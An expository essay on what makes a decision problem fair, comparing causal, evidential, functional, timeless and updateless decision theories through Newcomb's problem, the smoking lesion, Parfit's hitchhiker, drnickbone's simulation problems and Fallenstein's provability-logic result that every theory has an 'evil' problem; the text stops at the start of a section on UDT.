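# Fair decision problems: comparing decision theories on problems that reward only choices

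## What makes a decision problem fair

Decision theory studies how an agent ought to choose, given what it wants and believes. One way to compare rival theories is to imagine a decision problem, put a follower of each theory into it, and see who ends up with the most. The comparison is of little use if the problem favours one theory's followers from the outset. Some decision theorists now call a problem *fair* if its payoffs depend on what an agent chooses, or would choose, and on no other feature of the procedure (the agent's "algorithm") by which it reaches its choices. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute rely on this notion in defending their own theory, and their main example is a puzzle about two boxes.

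### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. Yudkowsky and Soares state it as follows in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). An agent stands before two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor, who has been right 99% of the time, has put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would leave box A behind. She has already made her prediction and left. The agent can take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only box B ("one-boxing"). The dollars stand for whatever the agent values.

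| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose many people play. One-boxers find the million 99% of the time and two-boxers find it 1% of the time, so the averages are:

- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

The predictor can be far less accurate than this. If she is equally reliable about both kinds of player, one-boxers do better on average whenever she is right more than 50.05% of the time.

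Taking both boxes yields more in each column of the table, with $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if box B is full and $1,000 instead of nothing if it is empty. The probability *p* that box B is full is held fixed, since the predictor has gone and nothing the agent does can move money into or out of the box. One-boxing then has an expected payoff of $1,000,000*p* and two-boxing $1,000,000*p* + $1,000, so two-boxing is better by $1,000 for every value of *p*.

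Neither calculation contains a mistake. They differ because only one lets the probability of a full box vary with the act being considered. The main decision theories are largely different answers to the question of whether it should.

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Taking or leaving box A has no effect on what is in box B, so a follower of CDT holds *p* fixed and takes both boxes. Because the predictor anticipates this choice, the follower usually gets $1,000.

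Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility conditional on learning that she performs it. Learning that she one-boxed would be strong evidence that box B contains the million. Unless she is already certain that she will two-box, she therefore expects $990,000 from one-boxing and $11,000 from two-boxing, and takes one box.

Yudkowsky and Soares propose functional decision theory (FDT), in which an agent chooses the output of her decision function that would lead to the best result, counting every place where that function is computed or predicted. A decision function is the rule that takes an agent from beliefs and goals to an action. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor's model of her to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which must agree on any sum. A follower of FDT who imagines two-boxing therefore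 imagines a box that is probably empty, so she one-boxes. A follower of timeless decision theory (TDT), Yudkowsky's forerunner of FDT, also one-boxes. In TDT, the agent chooses as if setting the output of her decision computation wherever it occurs.

Wei Dai invented updateless decision theory (UDT), according to *Updateless Decision Theory*, a wiki article on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate has taken place. Under UDT, an agent chooses a policy, which is a rule that assigns an action to each observation she might make. She picks the policy that is best by the beliefs she held before observing anything, and then acts on it. In Newcomb's problem she sees nothing that bears on the contents of box B, so her policy amounts to "take one" or "take both", and she takes one.

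### Why EDT's million does not settle the matter

EDT does well on Newcomb's problem, but the usual counterexample to it is the smoking lesion, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Brian Skyrms. In this imaginary world, smoking does not cause cancer, but an arterial lesion does, and the same lesion makes people love to smoke. Of the people with the lesion, 99% get cancer, compared with 1% of those without it. An agent who cannot tell whether she has the lesion must decide whether to smoke. She values smoking at $1,000 and not dying of cancer at $1,000,000.

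This problem has the same table as above, with smoking in place of two-boxing, refraining in place of one-boxing, and cancer in place of the empty box. If smoking is a reliable sign of the lesion, a follower of EDT calculates the same expected values as before, $990,000 for refraining and $11,000 for smoking, so she refrains. But refraining has no effect on the lesion, so she gives up $1,000 for better news about a condition she already has or lacks. A follower of CDT smokes and ends up $1,000 better off than if she had refrained.

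A follower of FDT also smokes, because the lesion contains no model of how she decides, whereas the predictor's action in Newcomb's problem depends on one. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, had already shown this difference using CDT alone, with a variant of the smoking lesion about chewing gum and throat abscesses. A follower of CDT who can bind herself in advance will gladly commit to one-boxing before the predictor examines her, because the commitment causes the box to be full. She has no reason to commit to avoiding gum, because no commitment changes her genes. Defenders of EDT can answer the smoking lesion with Ellery Eells's "tickle defence", which holds that an agent who notices her own craving already has the bad news, and smoking adds nothing to it. Yudkowsky and Soares grant this, but point out that the version of EDT that smokes for this reason also two-boxes.

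### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers have long drawn an argument from their winnings. Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, a short paper of 1981, reported it as a taunt that he and other two-boxers had to put up with: if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich? Spelled out, it runs like this. Both sorts of agent want money, and both know how the boxes get filled. One-boxers foreseeably end up with about a million and two-boxers with about a thousand. An agent who can foresee this and still takes both boxes is choosing badly by her own standards, so one-boxing is the rational choice. (Lewis replied that the riches were reserved for the irrational, and causal theorists still defend two-boxing in this way.)

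The word "foreseeably" is important because it excludes results that come from luck. Somebody wins the lottery every week, but a win doesn't show that buying the ticket was wise. Yudkowsky therefore counts a poor result against an agent's rationality only if she does worse systematically, over the long run, and expects to. An agent who follows CDT in Newcomb's problem meets both conditions.

Even so, the argument would vindicate almost any theory if a predictor rewarded the agents who followed it. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of an obviously bad rule, "pick whichever option comes first in the alphabet". If a predictor who is seldom wrong pays only those agents who choose by this rule and penalises all the others, "alphabetical decision theory" beats all its rivals on that problem. They also imagine a mind reader who gives an agent $1,000,000 if and only if she predicts that the agent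 follows EDT. A problem can also punish a theory's followers. *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, an article on the explanatory site Arbital, has a character named Omicron who hits followers of CDT on the head with a sledgehammer, whatever they choose. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that no decision theory outperforms all others in every setting, so riches can be evidence of rationality only if some problems are excluded.

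A problem can suit an agent that chooses alphabetically and still be fair. Sometimes the first option in the alphabet is also the best one. In that case, as Yudkowsky notes, an agent who maximises expected utility can work this out, choose the same option and collect the same payoff. The problem is unfair if the predictor rewards the agent for choosing alphabetically rather than for the option it chooses.

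### The definition and its clauses

That distinction is the core of the usual definition, which comes from LessWrong's wiki entry *Fair problem class*, last edited by Yudkowsky in January 2017. In a fair class of problems, agents' payoffs "depend only on their choices and policies, not directly on their algorithm". In the entry's example, a problem is fair if any agent that chooses X gets $10 and any agent that chooses Y gets nothing, because the payoff doesn't depend on why the agent chose as it did. The problem is unfair if the $10 goes only to an agent that chooses X *because* X comes earlier in the alphabet, and an agent that chooses X for another reason, such as wanting the money, gets nothing.

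The example suggests a rough test: a problem is fair if two agents who make the same choice for different reasons receive the same payoff. Newcomb's problem seems to pass. Yudkowsky described it this way in an earlier blog post, *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, where the predictor, Omega, pays all one-boxers the same amount regardless of their reasoning. Causal decision theorists can still dispute that the problem is fair, since the contents of the box depend on a prediction of the agent's choice and not on the choice itself.

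Yudkowsky and Soares word the condition differently, and in one respect more strictly. Informally, they call a problem fair when the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour "in the dilemma at hand".

The demand for accurate beliefs excludes problems in which the agent is misinformed about what she faces. An agent who believed she was playing checkers when she was playing chess would lose, and her loss would tell us little about her skill at making decisions. The demand also excludes the smoking lesion. The follower of EDT refrains because she believes that smoking goes with the lesion among people like her. But if those people also follow EDT, none of them smoke, and there is no such correlation. To make her belief true, one would have to place her in a population that decides differently from her, and hide from her both this fact and the facts about her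 own desires. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the problem "lies" to her and recommend that philosophers abandon it. So by their own standard EDT's loss there should not count against EDT, and they rest their case against the theory on other dilemmas.

The requirement that the outcome depend only on behaviour excludes the alphabetical predictor, Omicron, and the mind reader who pays followers of EDT. It also excludes a being who rewards people born with a particular gene, and a case from Yudkowsky and Soares that is closer to Newcomb's, in which a predictor scans an agent's brain, finds that he follows CDT, and punishes him for it. The word "only" restricts which facts about the agent the rules may mention. Outcomes in most problems also depend on luck and on the state of the world, and even in Newcomb's problem the prediction is wrong for one agent in a hundred. Yudkowsky's 2010 treatment allows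 a problem to involve coin tosses or outside facts, so two agents who choose alike may end up with different sums, provided that the rules give them the same *chances*.

The words "in the dilemma at hand" exclude problems that reward agents for their behaviour in other problems. For example, a mind reader might give $1,000,000 to anyone who would two-box if she ever faced Newcomb's problem. The prize depends on behaviour rather than on the theory behind it, but the behaviour belongs to a different problem. Yudkowsky and Soares give a second example, in defence of CDT. An agent may take $1 or $100, and there is a minute chance that a cosmic ray will make her do the opposite of what she would have done, in which case she must pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. Followers of CDT sensibly take the $100. If a second game punished everyone who takes the $100 in the first, followers of CDT would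 do badly in it, but this would not be evidence against CDT.

Not everyone on this side of the debate includes the restriction. In Arbital's introduction for philosophers, a problem counts as fair for FDT if it depends on any disposition to behave in any way, "in any situation". On that reading, the problem of the mind reader who pays Newcomb two-boxers is fair after all. A follower of FDT who knew of him when she came to the two boxes would have to weigh his million against the million in box B. Whether a problem is fair can thus depend on where one problem ends and the next begins, and neither wording gives a rule for deciding that.

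### Nozick's footnote

Newcomb's problem, as Nozick first published it, is not fair, because the payoff depends on how an agent chooses as well as on what it chooses. In the first footnote of his 1969 paper, Nozick added that the predictor leaves box B empty if he predicts that you will randomise your choice, for instance by flipping a coin. Suppose two agents each take only box B, one after thinking it over and the other because a coin came up "one box". If the predictor foresaw how each would decide, the first gets a million dollars and the second gets nothing. Yudkowsky concluded that Nozick's predictor responds to the agent's algorithm and not merely to its decision, and Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem* gives the same verdict.

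One could try to save the original by treating the coin flip as a third option beside one-boxing and two-boxing, so that the predictor is again responding to something the agent does. This is plausible for the coin but less so for the blue object, where the agent follows an odd rule in her head and does nothing an onlooker could see.

The common remedy is to change the problem. Yudkowsky supposes either that the agent has no coin or that the predictor can foresee how it will land. He also assumes that the predictor is equally reliable whatever algorithm the agent uses. This rules out a predictor who is right 99% of the time overall but is much better at predicting followers of EDT than followers of FDT. Such a predictor would give one-boxers of the two kinds different chances at the million. Yudkowsky and Soares omit the footnote from their statement of the problem. The current dispute about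 fairness is therefore over an amended Newcomb's problem, which keeps Nozick's boxes but drops his penalty for flipping a coin.

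## Whether Newcomb's problem is fair: acts, predicted choices and policies

Causal decision theorists agree that one-boxers end up richer. Their usual answer goes back to *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper 1978), which argued that if a good predictor rewards irrationality, irrational people will get rich. On this view, even the amended Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the predictor has set it up to disadvantage people who choose well. Yudkowsky (2010) responded by asking what sort of problem a causal theorist would accept as fair. He sorts problems by what their rules may mention about the agent.

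### What the rules may mention

Yudkowsky calls the procedure that determines an agent's payoff the *mechanism* of the problem. The classification depends only on which facts about the agent the mechanism uses. In an *action-determined* problem, the only facts about the agent it uses are the acts she has already performed. In a *decision-determined* problem, it may also use what she will choose in a decision she faces within the problem.

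Newcomb's problem uses the agent's choice twice. At 7 a.m. the predictor fills box B if the agent is the sort of person who will take only that box. At 8 a.m. her choice settles which boxes she gets. The 7 a.m. step comes before she has done anything, so the problem is not action-determined. But neither step refers to her genes or her reasoning, so it is decision-determined. Every action-determined problem is also decision-determined, since one can restate any rule about what the agent did as a rule about what she chooses at that point, but the reverse does not hold. Yudkowsky stresses that decision-determined problems are only a small extension of action-determined ones, because the agent makes the same choices in both and nothing else about her affects the outcome.

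It would be simpler to look at results, and to call a problem decision-determined if everyone who chose alike fared alike. Yudkowsky shows why this fails with an example about two vaccines. Each makes people ill for a while, and how long may depend on their genotype:

| | Vaccine A | Vaccine B |
|---|---|---|
| Genotype 1 | ill for a week | ill for a month |
| Genotype 2 | ill for a week | ill for a day |

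Suppose that nearly everyone so far has taken vaccine A, and that the few who took B all happened to have genotype 1. Everyone who chose A was ill for a week, and everyone who chose B was ill for a month. A person with genotype 2 who knows the table would still be foolish to take A, since B would make her ill for only a day. In the records, the choice alone seems to determine the outcome, and A looks like the rational pick, only because nobody with genotype 2 has ever taken B.

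Unequal payoffs can also mislead, since people whom the rules treat alike may receive different sums by luck. So the test has to apply to the mechanism, not to the observed payoffs.

### Unbeatable agents

Yudkowsky argues that no agent does better on action-determined problems than a follower of CDT who knows the mechanism. In these problems, being the sort of person who does X has no consequences beyond those of actually doing X. A follower of CDT weighs all the effects of her acts, so she overlooks nothing that affects her payoff. She would not pay to bind herself in advance or to avoid learning something.

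Some problems with predictors belong to this class. Suppose Newcomb's problem is repeated over several rounds and the predictor bases each prediction only on the agent's earlier choices. A follower of CDT will leave box A behind in the first round, because giving up $1,000 now causes the predictor to put $1 million in the next box. If the predictor can also anticipate her reasoning, however, she will take both boxes in every round. With five rounds, for example, she will take both boxes in the fifth because her choice can't affect any later box. The predictor foresees this and leaves the fifth box empty whatever she did earlier, so she has no reason to leave box A behind in the fourth round either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round.

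Decision-determined problems also have an unbeatable agent, whom Yudkowsky constructs and names Gloria. In these problems, every agent who makes a given choice gets the same outcome, or the same chances of each outcome, so each choice *d* has a single expected payoff, *V*(*d*). Gloria knows *V* and makes whichever choice has the highest value. A rival who chooses *e* can expect *V*(*e*), which cannot be higher than Gloria's expected payoff. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 90% of the time, *V* is $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing, so Gloria takes one box.

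The proof is short because its premises assume nearly everything. Yudkowsky assumes that Gloria knows the true mapping, and in constructing her he does not explain how she could derive it from ordinary beliefs about boxes and predictors. Explaining that is the hard part, and TDT was his attempt to do so. A follower of CDT who was given the mapping would still take both boxes. He can agree that two-boxers average $101,000, but he thinks the figure reflects which people find full boxes, not what his act will cause. Yudkowsky acknowledges this, and at that stage claims only that one can construct Gloria, not that she is rational.

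### From acts to policies

A causal theorist may object that Newcomb's problem misuses the agent's capacity to decide. On this view, people deliberate to bring about good consequences through their acts, and a predictor who rewards the decision before the act is like someone who pays people for believing that the sky is green. Yudkowsky answers with a story by Derek Parfit, now known among decision theorists as Parfit's hitchhiker. In Arbital's version, an agent is lost in the desert. A driver who is entirely selfish and very good at detecting lies offers her a lift into town if she promises to pay $1,000 on arrival. Nobody can make her keep the promise. She values her life at $1,000,000 and places no value on keeping her word.

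Once in town, she has nothing to gain by paying. A follower of CDT would keep the money, and so would a follower of EDT, who already knows she is safe and would not treat refusing as evidence that she is still in the desert. The driver predicts this and leaves them both to die. A follower of FDT pays $1,000 and lives. This driver is hard to accuse of setting out to reward irrationality. In Yudkowsky's version, the rescue costs $20 in food and petrol and brings in $100 if the passenger pays, so a driver who cares only about money has good reason to predict who will pay.

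The hitchhiker problem also widens the class beyond problems like Newcomb's, in which everyone gets to choose between the boxes. A hitchhiker whom the driver leaves behind never has to decide whether to pay, yet the driver's action depended on what she would have decided. The 2010 definition does not quite cover this case, since it restricts the mechanism to decisions that the agent definitely faces. The later definition from *Fair problem class* covers it by referring to "choices and policies", because a policy includes what the agent would do in town whether or not she gets there.

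Yudkowsky gives a different reason why real hitchhikers do not face a decision-determined problem. Some people blush more easily than others, and some sincerely believe that they will pay and then don't, so the driver's guess depends partly on things other than the choice. He calls such a problem "decision-contaminated". He thinks that even a tiny dependence on the agent's dispositions, say 0.0001, makes CDT's expected utilities slightly wrong. That is a reason to want a theory that can handle predicted choices, but the real-life problem still isn't fair, because the driver may treat two people with the same policy differently.

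Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, built dependence on policy into a formal model. In a Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that learns from rewards, the reward depends on the state of the world and the act. In their "Newcomblike decision process" it may also depend directly on the policy, which gives the probability of each act. In their version of Newcomb's problem, a full box is worth 10 and taking the second box adds 5. Let *p* be the probability that the agent's policy gives to one-boxing, which is also the probability that the box is full. The expected rewards are:

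- One-boxing: 10*p*
- Two-boxing: 10*p* + 5

For any fixed policy, two-boxing is better by 5. But the policy's average reward is *p* × 10*p* + (1 − *p*) × (10*p* + 5) = 5 + 5*p*. This is highest when *p* is 1, so the best policy is to always take one box. Since the model depends on the agent only through her policy and her acts, every problem of this form is fair by the definition in *Fair problem class*.

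### A class of fair problems for each theory

Arbital generalises from such cases, claiming that every decision theory has its own class of fair problems. For CDT, the payoff may depend only on the physical act. For FDT, it may depend on any disposition to behave in a certain way. For theories about programs that reason about one another's code, it may depend on whether other agents can *prove* that an agent will behave in a certain way. On this account, people tend to call a problem unfair when it depends on something their theory doesn't take into account.

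Arbital's *99LDT x 1CDT oneshot PD tournament as arguable counterexample* describes a case in which these classes do not nest, because moving from CDT to FDT loses a fair problem. A $20 bill lies in the street. Two days ago a predictor bombed an orphanage if the FDT algorithm's output is to pick up the bill. (Arbital tells the story about "logical decision theory", the family that includes FDT.) A follower of FDT leaves the bill, while a follower of CDT picks it up and chides the FDT follower for passing up money that anyone could have had.

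Followers of CDT consider this comparison fair because the bombing has either happened or not, it is the same for both passers-by, and picking up the bill now gets either of them $20. Followers of FDT consider it unfair because the same output goes with a bombed orphanage for her and not for him. Arbital accepts that the example technically refutes the claim that FDT's fair problems include all of CDT's. Yudkowsky's 2010 result still holds, because the predictor's rule names an algorithm, so the problem is neither action-determined nor decision-determined. But followers of CDT would still regard the problem as fair, which suggests that "action-determined" does not fully capture what they mean by "fair".

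### Rachel and Irene

In the orphanage case, both passers-by act in the same circumstances. In Newcomb's problem, the one-boxer usually faces a full box and the two-boxer an empty one, and causal theorists object to this difference. James Joyce made the point in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), using a version of the problem that Greene (2018) also discusses in *Success-First Decision Theories*. In this version, a rich psychologist stops you on a Monday and offers you a thousand-dollar bill. The previous Friday, he put $1,000,000 in your bank account if he predicted that you would refuse the bill.

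Rachel takes the $1,000 bill and Irene refuses it. When Irene asks Rachel why she isn't rich, Rachel replies that the million was never in her account, so $1,000 was the most she could have got. She admits that she wishes she were the type who refuses. But she envies Irene's options without endorsing her choice, since Irene too would have been $1,000 better off taking the bill. Lewis had put the complaint more bluntly: "we never were given any choice about whether to have a million."

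Wells (2019), in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, turns this complaint into a condition for treating winnings as evidence of rational choice. In his "Bluecomb" problem, an observer fills the opaque box if she judges that the agent has blue eyes. Each month blue-eyed Blue takes one box and makes a million, while green-eyed Green takes both and makes $1,000. Blue is far richer but wastes $1,000 a month by leaving the other box, and Green could not have done better. Wells concludes that winnings show who chose well only if the agents had an equal opportunity to succeed, meaning that the circumstances outside their control did not systematically differ. He then supposes that Newcomb's predictor uses a brain scan and fills the box for agents with a neural property E, which one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack. The two groups then differ systematically in something outside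 their control, as Blue and Green do, so the one-boxers' riches no longer show that they chose rationally.

Wells does not use his condition only to excuse CDT's losses. He also offers a problem that he thinks meets it and on which EDT loses. A fair coin decides whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000. The agent can take the box for free or, pointlessly, pay $3,000 for it. A predictor has guessed which she will do and set a light accordingly:

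- If the box holds the cheque and he predicted that she would take it for free, the light is on.
- If the box holds the invoice and he predicted that she would pay, the light is off.
- Otherwise he tossed a coin to set the light.

She may look at the light before deciding, or pay $2,000 to decide without looking.

Suppose the predictor is never wrong. If the light is on, a follower of EDT reasons that if she pays for the box, it certainly holds the cheque, and she gains $3,000. If she takes it for free, there is a one-in-three chance of the invoice, and she gains about $2,667 on average. So she pays. If the light is off, taking the box for free means a certain loss of $4,000, while paying means an average loss of about $3,667, so she pays again. Before she looks, she would much rather take the box for free, since the chance of a cheque is then 50% either way. She therefore pays $2,000 to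 avoid seeing the light, takes the box for free and loses $1,000 on average. A follower of CDT pays neither to avoid the light nor for the box, and gains $1,000 on average. Gloria would do the same, because no way of choosing has a higher average. A causal theorist and a defender of FDT can therefore agree here about who chose well.

Defenders of EDT dispute the verdict. *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, a reply in *Mind*, argues that Wells's example could be read as any of four problems, and that followers of EDT do at least as well as followers of CDT in each. It also presents a case in which followers of CDT have the same opportunities as followers of EDT but end up poorer.

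### What the two sides still disagree about

Yudkowsky and Soares deny that being a two-boxer is like having the wrong eyes. Even if an agent can't choose her decision procedure, she can choose what she does, and she only needs to predictably take one box to get the million. They also think that the charge of rewarding irrationality begs the question. The charge can explain why a theory that gives bad answers elsewhere, such as the alphabetical one, does well in a rigged case, but using it against one-boxing assumes that one-boxing is irrational.

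The mechanism test supports them on Bluecomb, whose rules mention eye colour. The brain scan is a harder case, because if the predictor looks for E, an agent who has E and takes both boxes gets $1,001,000, and the payoff depends on E as well as on the choice. Newcomb's problem is decision-determined only if the scan tracks the choice itself, however the agent reaches it. Yudkowsky assumes this when he makes the predictor equally reliable for every algorithm. A causal theorist can reply that any predictor must use something already in the agent's brain on the day of the prediction, which the agent can no longer change when she chooses.

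Joyce similarly says that Rachel can do nothing on Monday to change her type. Arbital answers that Rachel is working out her choice at that moment, and determines her type exactly as much as she determines her act. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that CDT and FDT both rely on impossible scenarios. In a deterministic world, a follower of CDT compares several imaginary acts, though only one is really possible. A follower of FDT likewise compares several outputs of a function that can have only one. If talk of control is suspect, this is a problem for both theories. The argument answers the objection that only FDT relies on impossible scenarios, but it doesn't show that FDT's scenarios are the right ones to choose by.

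So the two sides can agree on every payoff and still disagree about what to hold fixed when comparing options. Greene describes two experiments. If one varies only the act and keeps the bank account as it is, taking the bill is worth $1,000 more than refusing it. If one varies the agent's decision theory and lets the psychologist respond, theories that recommend refusing tend to earn $1 million. Anyone who calls the problem fair already assumes that the million depends on the agent's choice, whereas Wells counts it among the agent's circumstances.

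Lewis had hoped to break the tie by making one-boxers admit that a predictor could reward what they themselves consider irrational. He imagined a predictor who fills the box only if he foresees the choice that EDT advises against. But if EDT advises against one-boxing, then one-boxing is a sign of a million, and EDT recommends it after all. If EDT advises against two-boxing, then two-boxing is a sign of a million, and EDT recommends that instead. Such a predictor is therefore impossible, and Lewis regretfully called the result a standoff. *Richness and rationality* defends the similar view that the argument from riches does not resolve the debate over CDT. Gallow, in *Riches and Rationality*, tries to give the causal theorist a better answer. His two-boxer, Chloe, concludes that the sign of a rational agent is the wealth she creates over the long run rather than the wealth she ends up with.

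## Fair problems on which a decision theory still loses

A good decision theory can lose to a rival even on problems that look fair, where payoffs seem to depend only on what agents choose. In 2012 a LessWrong user called drnickbone published two such problems, on which followers of TDT do worse than followers of CDT. Similar problems exist for other theories, including any improved version of TDT.

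### Boxes filled by simulation

The first is a variant of Newcomb's problem. A predictor who always tells the truth presents the usual two boxes, with $1,000 in box A. She says she has already simulated a TDT agent facing this same problem. If the simulated agent took only box B, she put $1,000,000 in box B, and if it took both, she left box B empty. She uses this rule no matter who is choosing.

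A follower of TDT reasons much as in the original problem: the simulated agent runs the same computation as she does, so they will decide alike. If they both take two boxes she gets $1,000, and if they both take one she gets $1,000,000, so she takes one. A follower of CDT or EDT can work out that the simulated agent takes one box and that box B is therefore full. His own choice has no such link to the simulation, so he takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. If box A held $900,000, the follower of TDT would still leave it behind, and the follower of CDT or EDT would get $1,900,000. She would not gain by converting to CDT beforehand, because the simulated agent would convert too and box B would be empty.

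drnickbone's other problem has ten numbered boxes, and the agent may take only one. The predictor has run many simulations of a follower of TDT and put $1 million in the box that this agent is least likely to take. If several boxes tie, she uses the one with the lowest number. At least one box must have a probability of 10% or less, so a follower of TDT can't win more than 10% of the time. Her best plan is to pick at random, giving each box the same chance. All ten boxes then tie, the money goes into box 1, and she finds it one time in ten. Anyone else can work this out and take box 1, winning every time. With a hundred boxes, the follower of TDT would win only 1% of the time.

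Choosing at random is normally a good defence against being predicted. If a thief is trying to guess the combination of your safe, picking it at random is the best anyone in your position could do. Here the tie-breaking rule lets everyone predict where the money is, but only followers of TDT are unable to exploit it. The rule requires the predictor to recognise an exact tie. If she only counted choices in a finite number of simulations, chance would decide which box was chosen least often, and TDT's rivals would lose their advantage. drnickbone replied that the predictor could read the probabilities off the agent's code, or treat very small differences as ties.

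Both problems meet LessWrong's definition of fairness, because agents who take the same boxes get the same payoff, whatever their reasons. The predictor's rule mentions an algorithm, but not the chooser's. The simulated agent is a fixed part of the setting, like the $1,000 in box A, and would be there even if no TDT agent ever faced the problem. Gloria, the agent who knows what each choice pays, would take both boxes in the Newcomb variant and box 1 in the ten-box problem.

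### Attempts to exclude these problems

One could exclude both problems and the orphanage problem by calling any problem unfair if it simulates a named decision theory. But a predictor can simulate TDT without the problem statement mentioning TDT, and it may be very hard to tell whether a complicated computation is equivalent to TDT.

drnickbone also suggested versions that single out no theory, in which the predictor picks the agent to simulate at random. Suppose she is equally likely to simulate a follower of TDT, who takes one box, and a follower of CDT, who takes both. Box B is then full half the time. A follower of TDT averages $500,000 from taking one box, while a follower of CDT averages $501,000 from taking both. The follower of TDT still can't do better by taking both boxes. The simulated follower of TDT would do the same, box B would always be empty, and everyone would get $1,000.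 The follower of CDT does better because he benefits from the one-boxing of followers of TDT without having to one-box himself.

Another reply is to make followers of TDT less alike by adding a random bit to each one's code. In the ten-box problem, those with a 0 could always take box 1 and those with a 1 could always take box 2. If the predictor simulates an agent with a 0, boxes 2 to 10 tie as the least likely to be chosen, and she puts the money in box 2. If she simulates an agent with a 1, she puts it in box 1. A follower of TDT therefore wins if its bit differs from the simulated agent's, which happens half the time. Followers of CDT don't know which bit the predictor used, so they also win half the time. But if the predictor reveals the simulated agent's code, followers of CDT regain their advantage, and each version of TDT has a matching problem on which it loses. The bit also might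 not make any difference in the Newcomb variant, because two programs that differ by one bit may still be bound to give the same answer.

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a simpler case in a footnote to their paper on FDT. Fiona follows FDT, Carl follows CDT and Eve follows EDT. Suppose someone has a copy of Fiona and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. Fiona always loses, but Carl and Eve might win. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is intuitively unfair to Fiona, and that one should compare her result in this game with Carl's result in a game that punishes acting like Carl.

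This remedy works well for drnickbone's variant of Newcomb's problem. If the predictor simulates a follower of CDT instead, the simulated agent takes both boxes, box B is empty, and Carl gets $1,000. A follower of TDT gets $1,000,000 in the version built around her own theory, so she now does better than Carl. But Yudkowsky and Soares know of no principled and general way to turn a problem that is unfair to one theory into an equivalent problem for another, and they leave open whether an equivalent always exists. The conversion requires identifying which part of the setting stands for the theory, and that part may not be labelled. If the predictor picks the simulated agent at random from a mixture, for example, it is unclear what to replace. In the footnote, they therefore limit their claim that FDT seems to match or beat its rivals on all fair problems to those that are *intuitively* fair,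 and say that a satisfactory formal definition is still needed.

In *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)*, Diffractor (2018) tried to turn the remedy into a definition. In the example given there, a predictor foresees which of two boxes a follower of one particular theory would take, and puts $1,000 in the other. One box is shiny, and the agent values it at $10. A follower of the targeted theory can't get the $1,000, so she takes the shiny box. Everyone else takes the plain box and gets $1,000. If the predictor instead targets whatever theory the chooser follows, nobody gets more than $10.

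Diffractor proposed calling a problem "regret-free" if an agent who picks the best-scoring strategy would not gain by aiming at the best strategy for some other problem. This definition excludes the original example and allows the amended one. But it applies only to that kind of agent, so a problem can be rigged against other theories and still count as fair. Diffractor considered defining fairness separately for each agent, but then an ordinary problem could count as unfair to a simple agent merely because the agent was bad at it.

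### An evil problem for every theory

Benja Fallenstein made drnickbone's argument precise in 2015 using provability logic, which studies what a set of axioms can prove. The axioms here are Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. The symbol □ means "the axioms prove that", ¬ means "not", ⊤ is a trivially true statement, and ⊥ is a contradiction.

In a problem with two actions and two outcomes, a single statement *a*, "the agent takes action 1", can represent the agent. If *a* is false, she takes action 2. A decision problem is a formula *P*(*a*) that is true if she gets the good outcome and false if she gets the bad one. For example, suppose Newcomb's predictor never errs and the good outcome is getting the million. If action 1 is one-boxing, then *P*(*a*) is just *a*.

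A decision theory is a formula *T*(*u*) that is true if the theory recommends action 1, where *u* means "I get the good outcome". In this formula *u* may appear only inside a □, which means the agent can act on what she can prove about the problem but can't run the whole problem to see how it ends. Running it might never finish, because the problem includes her own decision. A theorem of provability logic guarantees that any such theory gives a definite action in any such problem.

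Fallenstein calls a problem extensional if it satisfies this formula for any two agents *a* and *b*:

(*a* ↔ *b*) → (*P*(*a*) ↔ *P*(*b*))

The double arrow means that two statements are both true or both false, and the single arrow means "if … then". In words, if two agents take the same action, they get the same outcome. The problem is *provably* extensional if provability logic can prove this. It always can if *a* never appears inside a □ in *P*(*a*).

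Now take any theory *T*, and let *b* mean "a follower of *T* takes action 1 in this problem". The evil problem for *T* is *P*(*a*) = ¬(*a* ↔ *b*), which gives the good outcome to exactly those agents who act differently from a follower of *T*:

| | A follower of *T* takes action 1 | A follower of *T* takes action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The chooser takes action 1 | Bad outcome | Good outcome |
| The chooser takes action 2 | Good outcome | Bad outcome |

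The problem is well defined, even though *b* describes behaviour in a problem that is itself defined using *b*. A follower of *T* can't act differently from herself, so the axioms prove that she gets the bad outcome. The statement *b* is therefore equivalent to *T*(⊥), a definite statement that describes what *T* recommends when the good outcome is impossible.

The problem is also provably extensional, because *a* appears only outside □. An agent that follows *T* always gets the bad outcome, but one of the two crude rules "always take action 1" and "always take action 2" gets the good one. Since *T* could be any theory in the framework, every theory has an evil problem, and none does best on all extensional problems.

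### What UDT can still achieve

Fallenstein also proved a positive result about a version of UDT that Vladimir Slepnev had formulated in provability logic. An agent who follows this version starts with the best outcome and looks for an action that she can prove would lead to it. If she finds one, she takes it. Otherwise she tries the next-best outcome, and so on. She goes through the actions in a fixed order. If she finds no proof for any outcome, she takes action 1.

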